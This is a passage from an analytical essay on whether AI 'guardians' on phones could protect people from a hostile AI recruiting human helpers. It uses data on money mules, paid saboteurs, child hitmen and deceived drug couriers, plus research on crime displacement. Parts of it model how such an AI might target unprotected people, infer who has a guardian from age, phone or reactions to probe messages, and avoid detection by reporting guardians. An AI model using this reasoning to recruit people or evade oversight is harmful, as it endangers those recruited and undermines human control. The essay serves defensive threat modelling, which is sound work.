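The people most likely to be recruited are mostly not the ones without guardians, judging by whom humans recruit today. Criminals and intelligence services already recruit strangers online by the thousand. Most of their known recruits are young or middle-aged and short of money, and many belong to the age groups that use AI assistants most. The clearest exception is older people whom fraudsters trick into carrying drugs.

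Human recruiters are only a rough guide to what a hostile AI would do, because they often choose people for reasons an AI may not share, such as that the person has a bank account or would get a lighter prison sentence. But records of human recruitment show who does harmful things at a stranger's request.

### Money mules

Money muling is a good example of an open role, because almost anyone with a bank account can do it without knowing where the money came from. According to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*, a 2023 operation involving 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter.

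Known mules are mostly young. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 mule cases in a British fraud database for the first half of 2026. People under 30 made up 57% of them, and 17% were under 21. Cardiff University's *Most money laundering arrests involve people under the age of 30* (2026) reports that 36 police forces in England and Wales recorded 14,493 money laundering arrests in the five years to January 2025. Adults under 30 accounted for 62%, though not everyone arrested for money laundering is a mule.

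Many mules don't know they are committing a crime. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine former mules aged 24 to 40 for *Lived experiences of money muling*, a study for the British Home Office. None had realised at the time that they were breaking the law. Some had answered job adverts. Interviewees described a job interview, a formal offer letter, and a copy of a real company's website that looked genuine even to an applicant who researched the firm. Fake job offers can therefore deceive younger people too.

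Young people also seem to know less about this crime. In a British poll of 2,233 people that Jeffreson and colleagues cite, 12% of those aged 16 to 24 recognised three examples of money muling as illegal, compared with 27% of those aged 55 to 75. A guardian could help a great deal by telling its owner that passing a stranger's money through a personal account may be a crime. But not everyone would mind that it was a crime. In a separate survey of 2,000 adults, Cifas found the share who called money muling "reasonable" had risen from 5% in 2021 to 21% in 2025.

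Warnings about strangers would miss many requests to move money. Jeffreson and colleagues also surveyed 99 people who had moved money for others on 251 occasions. The request came from a friend, partner or relative, including people they knew only online, in 80% of these cases, and from a stranger or a friend's contact in 10%. The 80% may include some innocent favours, since people often move money for friends. Still, a hostile AI would have reason to become an online friend first, or to pay one person to ask others. Guardians that trust their owner's contacts, as Google's call warnings do today, would miss both approaches.

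Young people may become mules more often simply because more recruiters ask them. *Millions of people in the UK are being drawn into bribery* (Gould, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 1,000 British adults. In the previous year, 11% had received a request to move money that could be linked to crime, and 7% had done it. Among people aged 18 to 40, the figures were twice as high for requests (22%) and nearly twice as high for moving the money (13%). Younger adults who got a request therefore agreed about as often as recipients in the whole sample (59% against 64%). The survey gives no sign that older people are harder to persuade, but only about 110 respondents had received a request, too few to rule out a real difference between the age groups. In the coverage model, age may affect the number of approaches much more than it affects *s*.

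The survey can't supply a value for *s*, however. Seven per cent of British adults would be about 3.7 million people, but the same press release suggests that tens of thousands may be moving money unknowingly or under pressure. The survey asked about receiving and passing on funds for others, which people also do for innocent reasons, such as collecting money for a birthday present. If most of the requests came from friends, the rate of agreement is also weak evidence of how people would respond to an unfamiliar AI.

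### People paid for sabotage

Russia's sabotage campaign in Europe is closer to what a hostile AI might need, because the recruits do physical work for an employer they often never meet. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) describes 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators between February 2022 and February 2026, using a dataset kept by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. They photographed infrastructure, put up posters, set fires and moved parcels. One courier carried explosives disguised as tins of corn between Lithuania, Germany and Poland.

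Money was the main motive, though the pay was often low. People who travelled to another country for a job mostly received a few hundred euros. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that some recruits got as little as $10. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then offered more money for more serious work, in some cases arson or explosives. A guardian that assessed each job separately might approve the first few, but it would be more likely to notice the escalation if it remembered earlier jobs.

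These recruits were somewhat older than money mules. Eleven of the 172 were under 18, and another fourteen were between 18 and 21. The German broadcaster DW reported an average age of 30 in an earlier version of the dataset, which had 131 perpetrators. The largest group is migrants from former Soviet countries, mostly in their thirties to fifties. Many were unemployed, in debt or in manual jobs, and many of the Ukrainians had fled the war. None of ICCT's five types of recruit consists of elderly people.

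Age alone would therefore be a misleading guide to who is covered. A refugee of 40 may use a chatbot every day and still have a guardian that cannot read Ukrainian or Russian. ICCT also describes a common pattern in which refugees from occupied territory were approached by someone they had known before the war who now worked for Russian military intelligence. A guardian would have little reason to flag a message from an old acquaintance in the owner's first language.

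About half of the perpetrators did not live in the country they attacked. Many came from Moldova, Serbia or Bulgaria, did the job and left at once. Poland has had the most incidents, 31. Even if everyone in Poland had a guardian, recruiters could still hire people elsewhere and send them in. A country's own coverage therefore gives it only partial protection, even against tasks that someone has to do inside the country.

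The youngest recruits often did not know who the client was, but United24 Media reports that many recruits knew they were working for Russia. Guardians could give new information to recruits who did not know, but those who knew had already decided that the money was worth it.

### Children hired for violence

Gangs in northern Europe hire children through messaging apps to shoot people, plant bombs and start fires. OCCRP's *Teenagers Hired as Hitmen in Nordic Gang Wars* (2025) cites a warning from Europol, the EU's police agency, that gangs were offering children as young as 13 up to €20,000. The Star's *Despair in Sweden as gangs recruit kids as contract killers* (2024) describes a 19-year-old who offered an 11-year-old boy 150,000 kronor (about $13,700), plus clothes and transport to the scene, to commit a murder. The boy knew what the job was and had already written on Instagram that he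 couldn't wait for his first dead body.

Europol set up a task force called GRIMM in 2025 to deal with this trade. It led to 280 arrests in its first year and identified more than 1,400 people, according to Associated Press' *Europol task force nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (2026), which gives no breakdown by age. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* lists 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 enablers and 6 instigators for the first six months. The number of recruiters may be high partly because the task force's main purpose was to disrupt recruitment. But if finding someone willing to shoot a stranger does take that much human work, an AI that could hold the conversations itself would relieve the gangs of one of their main burdens.

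The gangs' leaders rarely deal with the children in person. *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* (Riehle, 2025) explains that organisers often recruit and instruct young people remotely, which lowers the organisers' risk. Since a recruiter can get someone to commit serious violence without ever meeting them, an AI's inability to meet people would not by itself prevent it from recruiting them.

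Gangs want children partly because the law treats them more leniently. In Sweden, for example, children under 15 are below the age of criminal responsibility. A hostile AI would gain less from this leniency, since it may not care whether its helper goes to prison. But a child who expects a light penalty may be more willing to agree.

Recruitment into a gang also leaves little time for a warning. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå, 2025) found that young people start committing serious crimes as soon as they join a criminal network. It also found that older youths groom younger ones. If some of this grooming happens face to face, phone software would miss it.

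The surveys of AI use in Britain and the United States covered only adults, so they can't show how many 13-year-olds would have a guardian. Parents could install one, and it would find plenty to detect in chats that offer money for a violent "mission". Telling the boy in the Swedish case that the job was murder would have achieved nothing, so the guardian would have had to alert an adult. Children in care or living apart from their families may also have nobody to install a guardian for them. Some of Russia's youngest recruits were Ukrainian refugees who had arrived without their parents.

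### Older people deceived into carrying drugs

Some smugglers look for people who will not arouse suspicion or ask many questions. ICE's *DHS officials issue warning about scams targeting senior citizens* (2016) describes the cases behind the American investigation Operation Cocoon. American officers and their foreign counterparts intercepted 144 couriers, whose average age was 59. The oldest was 87. Together they were carrying 496 kilograms of drugs, an average of about 3.4 kilograms each.

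The fraudsters promised an inheritance or a business deal and paid for a trip to meet "attorneys" or "business partners" in several countries. Before the last flight, someone asked the traveller to take the next contact a small gift, such as chocolates, soap or picture frames, with drugs hidden inside. These recruits expect money but don't know they are carrying drugs. The method is still in use. WiredGov's *Jailed* (2025) reproduces a British police announcement about two German men, aged 80 and 67, who flew into London in October 2024 with about three kilograms of methamphetamine each, hidden in sweets.

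Of all the known recruits, these people match the original worry best, since they are older and many probably use AI less than younger adults do. But they are not the most isolated people in their age group. The fraudsters found them through social media, online begging and phone calls, and the travellers were fit enough to fly around the world. According to DSIT, only 46% of British people aged 85 and over use the internet. A guardian that screens online messages would do little to protect the rest, but a recruiter who works only online could not reach them either, though an AI can still phone them.

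A guardian could have recognised the story, which hardly changed from one victim to the next, but it is much less clear whether the travellers would have listened. American agents warned some of them before departure, but they still booked the trip and were caught abroad with drugs. The fraudsters had told them not to believe anyone who claimed to be from the police. A recruiter could just as easily tell people that their guardian is broken or works for the bank. Agents did persuade a 97-year-old man to stay at home, so a warning can work even late in the process.

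Phishing tests, in which researchers send fake emails and count how many people click on a link, are a poor measure of older people's vulnerability to recruitment. A click takes a second and seems to commit the person to nothing, while a courier has to agree to a trip, pack, board several flights and accept a package, with days in which to have second thoughts. Many people who click would never do that, and some who ignore every strange link might do it for an online friend. A test on older volunteers alone also can't show whether younger people would do better. Ofcom's mock-email tests did compare age groups, and the older internet users did better.

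### Believers

Few people in the sabotage data helped out of conviction, but those who did were the most committed. ICCT identified a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 of the 172 perpetrators (15%), and all but one of those 26 knew they were working for Russian intelligence. Most still accepted money. They were often paid several thousand euros, probably because they were prepared to carry out more sophisticated attacks. Some had approached the Russian services themselves, so a guardian that screens incoming messages would not have caught the first contact.

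Recruiters also use beliefs unrelated to their own cause. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house. A guardian could have checked that claim. Learning that it was false might have stopped someone who cared who lived there, though probably not someone who mainly wanted the bounty.

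Terrorism arrests suggest that many people drawn in by extreme beliefs are very young. Fortune (2026) reports that about a third of the people arrested for terrorism in the EU were under 18, mostly boys. Jihadist cases made up more than 70% of the arrests. Boys of that age may well use AI every day, but those who want to belong to a violent movement have a strong reason to hide that from anything their parents installed.

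### Does loneliness make people easier to recruit?

Lonely people may be easier to recruit, but the evidence does not show that loneliness is the cause. Jeffreson and colleagues compared 99 people who had moved money with 109 who said they would be willing to but had not. Of those who had moved money, 58% reported isolation or loneliness in the previous five years, compared with 47% of those who had not. With groups this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in eight. The gap in severe financial stress was wider, at 51% against 34%, and is less likely to be due to chance. Neither group was a random sample, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

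The order of events is also unclear. The survey asked about the previous five years, and some former mules said being found out left them ashamed and isolated. Others lost their bank accounts, which could cause financial stress. The comparison leaves out everyone who was unwilling from the start, so it can't show whether loneliness makes people willing. To test that, researchers would have to measure loneliness before anyone was approached, then follow people for years.

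Sometimes the recruiter causes the isolation. One woman's abusive partner blocked her friends and relatives on her phone and let her think they had blocked her. When he suggested that she move money for pay, she saw nothing wrong with it, because by then she had no one else to listen to. A guardian could have shown her that he had blocked them, unless he had switched it off too.

ICE suggests that loneliness helped the drug smugglers recruit people too, but this is the investigators' opinion and wasn't tested against a comparison group. The arrest figures for young extremists don't include data on loneliness.

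The interviews give some evidence that isolation could make it harder to get out. Asking a trusted friend or relative for advice was often a crucial step, because it confirmed that something was wrong. People with nobody to ask would not get that second opinion, but a guardian could offer one.

The two groups differ more clearly in whether they had been victims before. Among the mules, 60% had been victims of fraud in the previous five years and 37% of another crime, compared with 38% and 14% of the willing people who had not moved money. Some mules may have counted the muling itself as fraud against them. But the pattern fits what couriers have told police in Australia. The Australian Federal Police's *Scam victims aiding attempted drug imports* reports 18 arrests after October 2021, and some of those arrested said that criminals had coerced them into the role after they fell for an online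 scam. Recruiters may keep lists of people who have agreed to earlier requests. If so, the most useful time to give someone a guardian may be just after they report a fraud.

### Who is missing from the arrest figures

Arrests and bank records show only the people investigators caught, but a hostile AI would gain most from helpers who are never caught. In the 2023 operation against money mules, fewer than one in ten of the identified mules were arrested, even if all 1,013 arrests were of mules.

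The figures also depend on how cases are detected and recorded. British mule cases rose 69% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and a new filing category. A year earlier, Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reported a 17% fall in filings, mostly because of fewer cases among people under 30, even as mule accounts were surging. If banks look hardest at new accounts with sudden large deposits, they will find more students than pensioners. The Which? article *5 signs your loved one is a money mule* warns that gangs also want older people's accounts because they have held them for years. The anonymous survey reported by Gould, which does not depend on arrests, still finds more muling among the young,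 so the age pattern is probably real, but the bank figures may exaggerate it.

Known saboteurs are probably even less representative. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and ICCT notes that they rarely identify the perpetrators. Those they do catch may be the careless or poorly paid ones. Police may also more readily believe an 80-year-old drug courier who claims to have been tricked than a 25-year-old with the same story, which would make deceived couriers seem older on average than they really are.

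### Who holds scarce roles?

Nearly all of these cases involve open roles, which require no special access. Russia carried out 151 known incidents mostly with people who had no such access, so there is much less evidence about who would agree to tasks that require it, such as opening a laboratory freezer or approving a robot's software.

People with specialist access often have degrees and office jobs, so guardian coverage among them could be well above the national average. But a guardian supplied by an employer may monitor only the work account and miss messages a recruiter sends to the person's own phone.

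Cleaners and security guards who can open the same doors as the scientists may be much less well covered. They are often badly paid, may work for a contractor and may not speak the country's main language well. They have more in common with the indebted migrants in ICCT's data than with the scientists, and an employer that bought guardians only for its own professional staff would leave them without one.

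The most worrying insider may be one who volunteers. In the sabotage cases, people who believed in the cause took on the more sophisticated attacks, and some had sought out their handlers. An engineer who came to think that an AI deserved to be free might do the same, no matter how good their guardian was.

### How the routes compare

If younger people are both the most likely to be recruited and the most likely to own guardians, coverage among potential helpers could be above average, the reverse of the earlier example of uneven coverage. If 95% of potential helpers had guardians instead of 90%, and guardians stopped nine attempts in ten, the open role would still attract about 725 willing helpers, down from 950.

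| Route | Likely recruits | Likely coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Teenagers and young adults short of money, indebted migrants in their thirties to fifties, people with criminal records | Fairly high ownership among the young, but many may ignore warnings. Lower among migrants and people hired from poorer countries |
| Deception through a job offer or a favour | Young adults looking for work, friends of earlier recruits | Fairly high, but the guardian may not question a known contact |
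| Deception through an inheritance or business deal | People in their late fifties and older | Lower, and some would distrust a warning |
| Attachment | People who are isolated, or whom the recruiter has isolated | Unknown, and probably low for those with nobody to install a guardian |
| Belief | Teenage boys, committed adults, some insiders | Ownership may be high, but few would listen |
| Coercion | People in abusive relationships, earlier victims of fraud or other crime, helpers who try to stop | Unknown, and the person applying pressure may control the phone |

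## Does protecting some people turn attackers toward the rest?

Guardians could lead a hostile AI to target people without them, but only if it can approach a limited number of people and can tell who is protected. In that case, unprotected people would be approached more often than if nobody had a guardian, and the hostile AI might find as many helpers as before. The nearest evidence comes from burglary and car theft, where some crime moves to unprotected targets, though usually less than the protection prevents.

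### Visible and hidden protection

A thief can see some protections, such as bars on a window, before he breaks in. He discovers others, such as a safe, only once he is inside. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, modelled how much householders would spend on each kind. Bars and safes can both reduce what a thief takes, but only bars can make him try another house instead, which Shavell calls the diversion effect.

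Suppose a household spends *x* on protection, has a chance *p* of a break-in, and would lose *L(x)* if one happened. Theft then costs it, on average,

p × L(x) + x

If protection is hidden, one household's spending doesn't change *p*, the chance that thieves target its house. The household keeps spending until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected losses. If protection is visible, another dollar also lowers *p*, because thieves go elsewhere. Households therefore spend more on visible protection, and part of what they pay for is moving burglaries to other houses.

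If every household fits the same bars, nobody diverts a thief to a neighbour. But theft now pays less everywhere, so thieves attempt less of it, which Shavell calls the deterrence effect. Hidden protection, such as a safe, can also deter thieves if they know from experience how common it is. Householders ignore this benefit because one safe makes almost no difference to thieves' overall behaviour, so people buy fewer safes than would be best for them as a group. They may buy too many bars or too few, depending on whether the diversion effect is larger than the deterrence effect.

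A hostile AI may be harder to deter than a thief. In Shavell's model, thieves stop when the next theft would take more effort than it is worth, and they stop sooner if each theft brings in less. An AI whose whole plan depends on one courier might keep trying however hard couriers are to recruit. *Private Security* (Koo and Png, 1994) found that visible protection is more likely to divert crime than to deter it when the property is valuable or when criminals can easily find other victims. Both conditions hold when a hostile AI needs to recruit someone for an important plan.

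*“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that diverting a crime to someone else can reduce the total harm, because people who would suffer most from it tend to take more precautions. This could apply to fraud if a loss would ruin one person and only annoy another. Diverting recruitment doesn't have this benefit, because the completed plan does the same damage whoever is recruited to carry out a task such as delivering a parcel.

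### How far the risk could shift

The earlier example of an open role had 50 million adults, one in 10,000 of whom would agree, with *c* and *e* both at 0.9. If the hostile AI can make 10,000 approaches and can't tell who has a guardian, about 9,000 of them go to people who do. Each person without a guardian has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being approached, the same as if guardians did not exist.

If the AI can tell who has a guardian, all 10,000 people it contacts will be among the five million without one. Each of those five million then has a 1 in 500 chance of being contacted, ten times the chance before anybody had a guardian. The AI can still expect one helper, and its chance of finding at least one is still 63%.

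The table shows the expected number of helpers, followed by the chance that a particular person without a guardian is approached.

| Approaches | No guardians | Guardians the AI cannot see | Guardians the AI can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 (0.02%) | 0.19 (0.02%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| 5 million | 500 (10%) | 95 (10%) | 500 (100%) |
| 20 million | 2,000 (40%) | 380 (40%) | 650 (100%) |
| 50 million | 5,000 (100%) | 950 (100%) | 950 (100%) |

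When the AI can make fewer approaches than there are unprotected people, visible guardians multiply those people's risk by 1/(1 − c), where c is the share of people with guardians. The factor is 2 at 50% coverage, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%, so the last people to get a guardian would be the most exposed. The number of people who help the AI starts to fall only when it runs out of unprotected people and has to approach protected ones. With 10,000 approaches, that doesn't happen until coverage passes 99.98%. If the AI can approach everyone, guardians don't increase the risk to unprotected people, because it would have approached them anyway.

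Even guardians that the AI can't detect could increase other people's exposure if the AI kept approaching people until someone agreed. In this example, it would need about five times as many approaches as without guardians, so everyone would be about five times as likely to be approached. The person who finally agreed would have no guardian in 53% of cases, although only a tenth of the population lacks one.

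In all these examples, displacement at worst cancels the public benefit of guardians. The hostile AI would end up with more helpers than if guardians did not exist only if it could learn something new about who was easy to recruit from who lacked a guardian. For example, if unprotected people were twice as likely to agree as the average adult, an AI that approached only them could expect two helpers from 10,000 approaches instead of one. The known cases of human recruitment don't suggest such a general pattern, since many of the recruits were young adults, who would probably be among the first to own guardians.

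A hostile AI would also have little reason to avoid people whose guardians work badly. If a guardian reduces a person's chance of agreeing by a fraction *e*, the AI does better to approach that person when they would be, without the guardian, more than 1/(1 − *e*) times as likely to agree as the unprotected alternative. This threshold is ten times as likely when *e* is 0.9, but only twice as likely when *e* is 0.5, which is close to the value implied by Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment. A 20-year-old in debt with a mediocre guardian might then be a better prospect than a comfortable pensioner with none. Displacement would therefore become a bigger problem as guardians improved.

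### Car trackers in Mexico

Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied a case in which thieves could tell which cars had protection. Lojack is a radio device hidden in a car that lets trackers find the car after a theft. From 2001, Ford fitted it free of charge to certain new models sold in participating Mexican states, eventually four of them, and its distributors advertised this heavily. Thieves could therefore identify protected cars by their model, even though the device itself was hidden.

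Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared thefts in each group of cars with thefts in the same group before the programme, allowing for trends in each state. He avoided the more usual method of using cars in other states as a control group, because the programme might have moved thefts there.

Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, from an average of 247 a year to 128. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, from an average of 42. This increase equals 18% of the 119 thefts prevented. It was concentrated in states within 320 kilometres, where the risk of theft rose by 156%. Ford's programme therefore seems to have prevented far more thefts than it displaced, but it left some owners much worse off.

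The true share displaced may be higher than 18%, because some thefts could have moved to other models. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign of this, and he suggests that thieves were stealing to order for the parts market, where one model can't replace another. But even if all 119 prevented thefts had moved to other models, thefts of those models in the four states would have risen by only 3% from 3,873 a year. The study's best estimate is a fall of 298 with a standard error of 236, so an increase of 119 is within the usual margin of error. Convictions for theft in general also rose by about 10% in the states with the programme, though the rise was not statistically significant. It could mean that thieves had turned to other kinds of theft or that the police were catching more car thieves.

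A hostile AI that needs someone for a scarce role is in a similar position to a thief who needs parts for a particular Ford. Suppose the AI wants a keyholder at any one of forty laboratories and has time to work on only a few. If half the laboratories visibly protect their staff, each of the other twenty becomes twice as likely to be chosen. In an open role, almost any adult can replace any other, so the AI would have far more alternatives than the Mexican thieves had. Distance would also matter less, as long as the AI could write in the person's language and pay them.

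The study implies that researchers testing guardians need to count helpers across the whole population and in neighbouring countries, before and after people get guardians. If a recruiter approached only unprotected people, comparing people with and without guardians would make the guardians look perfect, even if the recruiter found as many helpers as before.

After the first year, owners in Mexico had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service. Only 60% did, and thieves couldn't tell which cars still had it. Theft risk was 51% lower in the first year and 44% lower in the second, so the owners who stopped paying seem to have kept much of the benefit. In American cities, thieves could never tell which cars had the device, and *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) links it to a sharp fall in car theft generally.

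### Burglary in Buenos Aires

Displacement would be more troubling if it pushed crime toward people who could not afford protection. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky looked for this in Buenos Aires, where crime rose steeply in the 1990s (*Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave*, 2006). In 2002 a polling company asked 500 households about robberies since 1990. The researchers divided the households into richer and poorer halves using an index of education, occupation and possessions.

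| Share of households reporting | Richer, 1990–94 | Richer, 2001 | Poorer, 1990–94 | Poorer, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery at home | 11% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Robbery in the street | 12% | 38% | 8% | 31% |
| Private security | 7% | 23% | 2% | 10% |
| An alarm | 10% | 25% | 2% | 8% |

The first period lasted five years and the second only one, so the robbery rates cannot be compared directly, but the change in the gap between richer and poorer households is still informative. Richer households had been twice as likely as poorer ones to be robbed at home, but by 2001 they were slightly less likely to be. Money buys little protection against street robbery, which rose by similar amounts in both groups.

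Di Tella and colleagues estimated that robbery at home would have risen by 4 percentage points if nobody had bought more protection. Poorer households' own alarms and guards should have limited the rise in those households to 2.9 points, but it was about 7. The researchers conjecture that the extra 4.1 points were burglaries diverted from richer homes. They could not reject the hypothesis that thieves had moved every burglary the rich avoided, but with a survey of 500 households, it would also be hard to reject the hypothesis that they had moved far fewer.

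Other explanations are possible. Ronconi (2010), in *Comment on "Crime Distribution and Victim Behavior during a Crime Wave"*, suggests that the economic crisis and the spread of paco, a cheap smokable cocaine residue, may have produced new burglars who stole from their neighbours. The survey did not collect information about the offenders, so it can't show which explanation is right. Ronconi also asks why a burglar put off by an alarm at one rich house would go to a poor one, when three quarters of the rich houses had no alarm.

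Giving some people guardians could shift recruitment toward people without them. A recruiter who wants students short of money, and finds that most of them have guardians, would probably look next for students who don't. Displacement may therefore first affect the unprotected people who most resemble the protected ones, rather than the oldest or poorest people.

### How often does crime move?

Displacement is far from inevitable. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to make crime harder or less rewarding in particular settings, which gave them 574 observations of what happened to crime elsewhere. They found displacement in 26% of the observations, while in 27% crime also fell among targets that the project had not covered. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than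 the project's reduction in crime.

The percentages show how often displacement appeared but don't measure its size. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or its opposite, and it advises using the numbers only as a general guide. Most research of this kind looks for crime that moves a short distance soon after a project begins, so it could easily miss a recruiter who gave up on one country and moved to another.

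The usual explanations for limited displacement also depend on offenders being human. Burglars prefer areas they know, and finding suitable houses somewhere new takes time and involves unfamiliar risks. Many crimes are unplanned, so someone who finds a locked door may go home. A hostile AI looking for a courier would have no home district, and it would still need a courier after the first refusal. The reviews are a good reason to doubt that protecting some people always endangers others, but they are weak evidence about a recruiter that works online.

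### When conversations become cheap

Human scammers choose their targets because talking to people takes time. Herley uses this to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria, even though many readers see it as a warning sign. In one online collection, 51% of the emails gave Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and 34% named another West African country. Sending the emails takes almost no effort, but every reply begins a long correspondence. A far-fetched story puts off people who would take up much of the scammer's time before becoming suspicious, so those who still reply are the most promising targets.

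The scammer would not need this filter if it paid to talk to everyone. In Herley's model, that is the case when

d > C / (G + C)

Here *d* is the share of people who would eventually fall for the scam, *C* is the cost of one conversation, and *G* is the net gain from a success. If one person in 10,000 would fall for it and a conversation costs $20, each success has to bring in about $200,000. If an AI could hold the same conversation for two cents, about $200 would be enough.

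Displacement could therefore fall if conversations take few resources, since an AI that can talk to everyone has less reason to pick out people without guardians. But those people would not be safer. In the example of the open role, raising the number of approaches from 10,000 to 50 million makes it certain that the recruiter will contact each of them. The stories might also become more believable, because the AI would no longer need to discourage sceptical readers.

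A hostile AI might contact few people, because each approach risks exposing it. If guardians could report it, it would have a further reason to avoid the people they protect. It may therefore be most likely to turn to unprotected people if it is patient and careful and needs only a few helpers.

### Could a hostile AI tell who has a guardian?

A good guess about who had a guardian would be enough for a hostile AI to shift some of the risk to people without one. Age would be an obvious clue, but probably a weak one. Suppose coverage in the United States matched chatbot use, at 66% of adults under 30 and 23% of those aged 65 and over, and guardians stopped half the attempts. An attempt that would succeed without a guardian would then succeed 67% of the time with the younger group and 88.5% with the older one. If both groups were equally susceptible, choosing older people would therefore raise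 the success rate by about a third. The advantage would disappear if older people were less than about three quarters as likely to agree as younger ones.

The type of phone could reveal more, since today's scam warnings work only on certain models. Language, country and job would add clues. Several weak clues together might separate protected people from unprotected ones fairly well, though the AI would have to learn which clues mattered. It would also make mistakes. An 85-year-old with an old phone may have a daughter who screens every call, and someone with the newest phone may have switched the warnings off. The more mistakes the AI made, the closer the result would be to what happens when it cannot see who has a guardian.

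Attackers can detect some kinds of protection. Google's call warnings beep to notify the other party, so a caller who hears the beep could hang up and try someone else. In Buenos Aires, the main alarm companies put stickers on their customers' front doors. Guardian owners who worried about fraud might welcome something similar, since a scammer who knew about the guardian might leave them alone. But if the same guardian screens for both fraud and recruitment, a sign that deters scammers would also let a hostile AI see whom to avoid.

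Sellers might have to choose between reaching more people and protecting those they don't reach. Gonzalez-Navarro describes this trade-off for Lojack. In the United States, keeping the device hidden spread its benefits widely, but too few people bought it. The visible programme in Mexico put it in more cars but harmed owners elsewhere. In Shavell's model, individuals gain more from protection that others can see, which is a reason to expect the same trade-off with guardians.

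Even a guardian with no outward sign could be revealed by its owner's behaviour, since the owner might suddenly stop replying, ask for proof of identity, or mention the warning. A suspicious opening message could also sort people as the emails about Nigeria do. If guardians stopped 99% of these openings and unprotected people reacted as usual, then at 90% coverage about 92% of the willing people who continued the conversation would have no guardian. In practice, a crude opening would put off many unprotected people too, and each warning it triggered would give somebody a reason to report it.

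### Where the comparison with theft breaks down

Theft has a partial remedy for displacement that recruitment lacks. In Koo and Png's model, when one potential victim spends more on security, others do the same, because nobody wants to be the easiest target. Households that burglars target more often have an obvious reason to buy an alarm. But someone without a guardian might experience displaced recruitment as a few more offers of forty dollars for an errand. They may not see these offers as dangerous, so displacement would lead few of the people it affected to get a guardian.

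Fraud is a closer comparison than theft, since the offender has to win someone's cooperation and can work from anywhere. Google has introduced its scam warnings at different times on different phones and in different countries, so researchers could measure displacement by checking whether fraud increased among people with unsupported phones after others in the same country got the warnings. An increase would suggest that fraudsters can tell who is protected, or at least that they quickly give up on protected people and move on. Finding no increase would be less informative about a hostile AI, because a fraudster with plenty of other victims has little need to find out who is protected.

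## Can protected people shield the unprotected?

If guardians reported recruitment attempts, and a hostile AI could not tell who would report it, they could also protect people without guardians. The hostile AI would risk exposure every time it contacted a stranger. If a report ended its campaign early, everyone it had not yet contacted would be safer, with or without a guardian. Hidden trackers in American cars seem to have protected cars without them in the same way, though an AI recruiter would be harder to stop than a car thief.

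### Hidden trackers in American cities

Ford publicly fitted Lojack trackers to certain cars in Mexico, but in the United States any owner could buy one, and no sticker showed which cars had it. Because the device did not stop a thief from taking the car it was in, any general fall in theft would benefit owners with and without it.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt looked for such a fall in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. *Lojack*, lecture slides on their study, describes data on 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, including the local economy, policing and the age of the population. Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994, so the researchers could compare places with and without it.

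*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports an estimate that every three Lojack devices in a central city prevented one car theft a year. The effect is surprisingly large, since only about 2% of cars had the device after five years. In the cities with Lojack, thieves took about 18 cars a year for every 1,000 residents, or 18,000 in a city of a million people. If that city had 500,000 cars, 2% coverage would mean 10,000 devices and about 3,300 fewer thefts a year, a fall of 19%. This is within the range of 10% to 50% that Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) gives for the American reductions in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*.

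Even a few trackers could matter because professional thieves steal many cars. Many stolen cars went to "chop shops", which broke them up for parts. If 3% of cars have a tracker and a shop takes in 50 cars a year, the chance that at least one has a tracker is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. With 100 cars it is 95%. A single signal can lead the police to the whole business, and in Los Angeles Lojack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops. Thefts of cars with Lojack ended in arrest three times as often as thefts of other cars.

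The later history of car theft gives some reason for doubt. Theft peaked at around the same time, in 1991, in states without Lojack. In New York it fell sharply for three years before the device arrived in 1994, and in Miami it kept rising for several years after the device arrived. Cities with Lojack also had more car theft than the average city in the study, so some of the decline there may have been a return to normal. Boston is better evidence for the device. Car theft there fell from 1986, the year Lojack arrived, while violent crime kept rising until 1991, so a general fall in crime can't explain the drop. Lojack probably did reduce theft, but the exact ratio of one theft to three devices is less certain.

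Ayres and Levitt calculated that Lojack's buyers received less than a tenth of its total benefit. They concluded that far too few people would buy it, and that insurers' discounts were much too small to make up the difference. Buyers did have a better chance of getting a stolen car back, since police recovered 95% of stolen cars with the device, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars. A guardian's owner, by contrast, would get almost nothing from a report that protected strangers. But people might buy a guardian to protect themselves from fraud, and that guardian could also make reports that protect others.

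### How soon would someone report the recruiter?

Suppose that when a hostile AI approaches a covered person, the guardian reports it with probability *r*. If the AI picks people at random, each approach has a chance *c* × *r* of producing a report, so the first report comes after an average of

1/(c × r)

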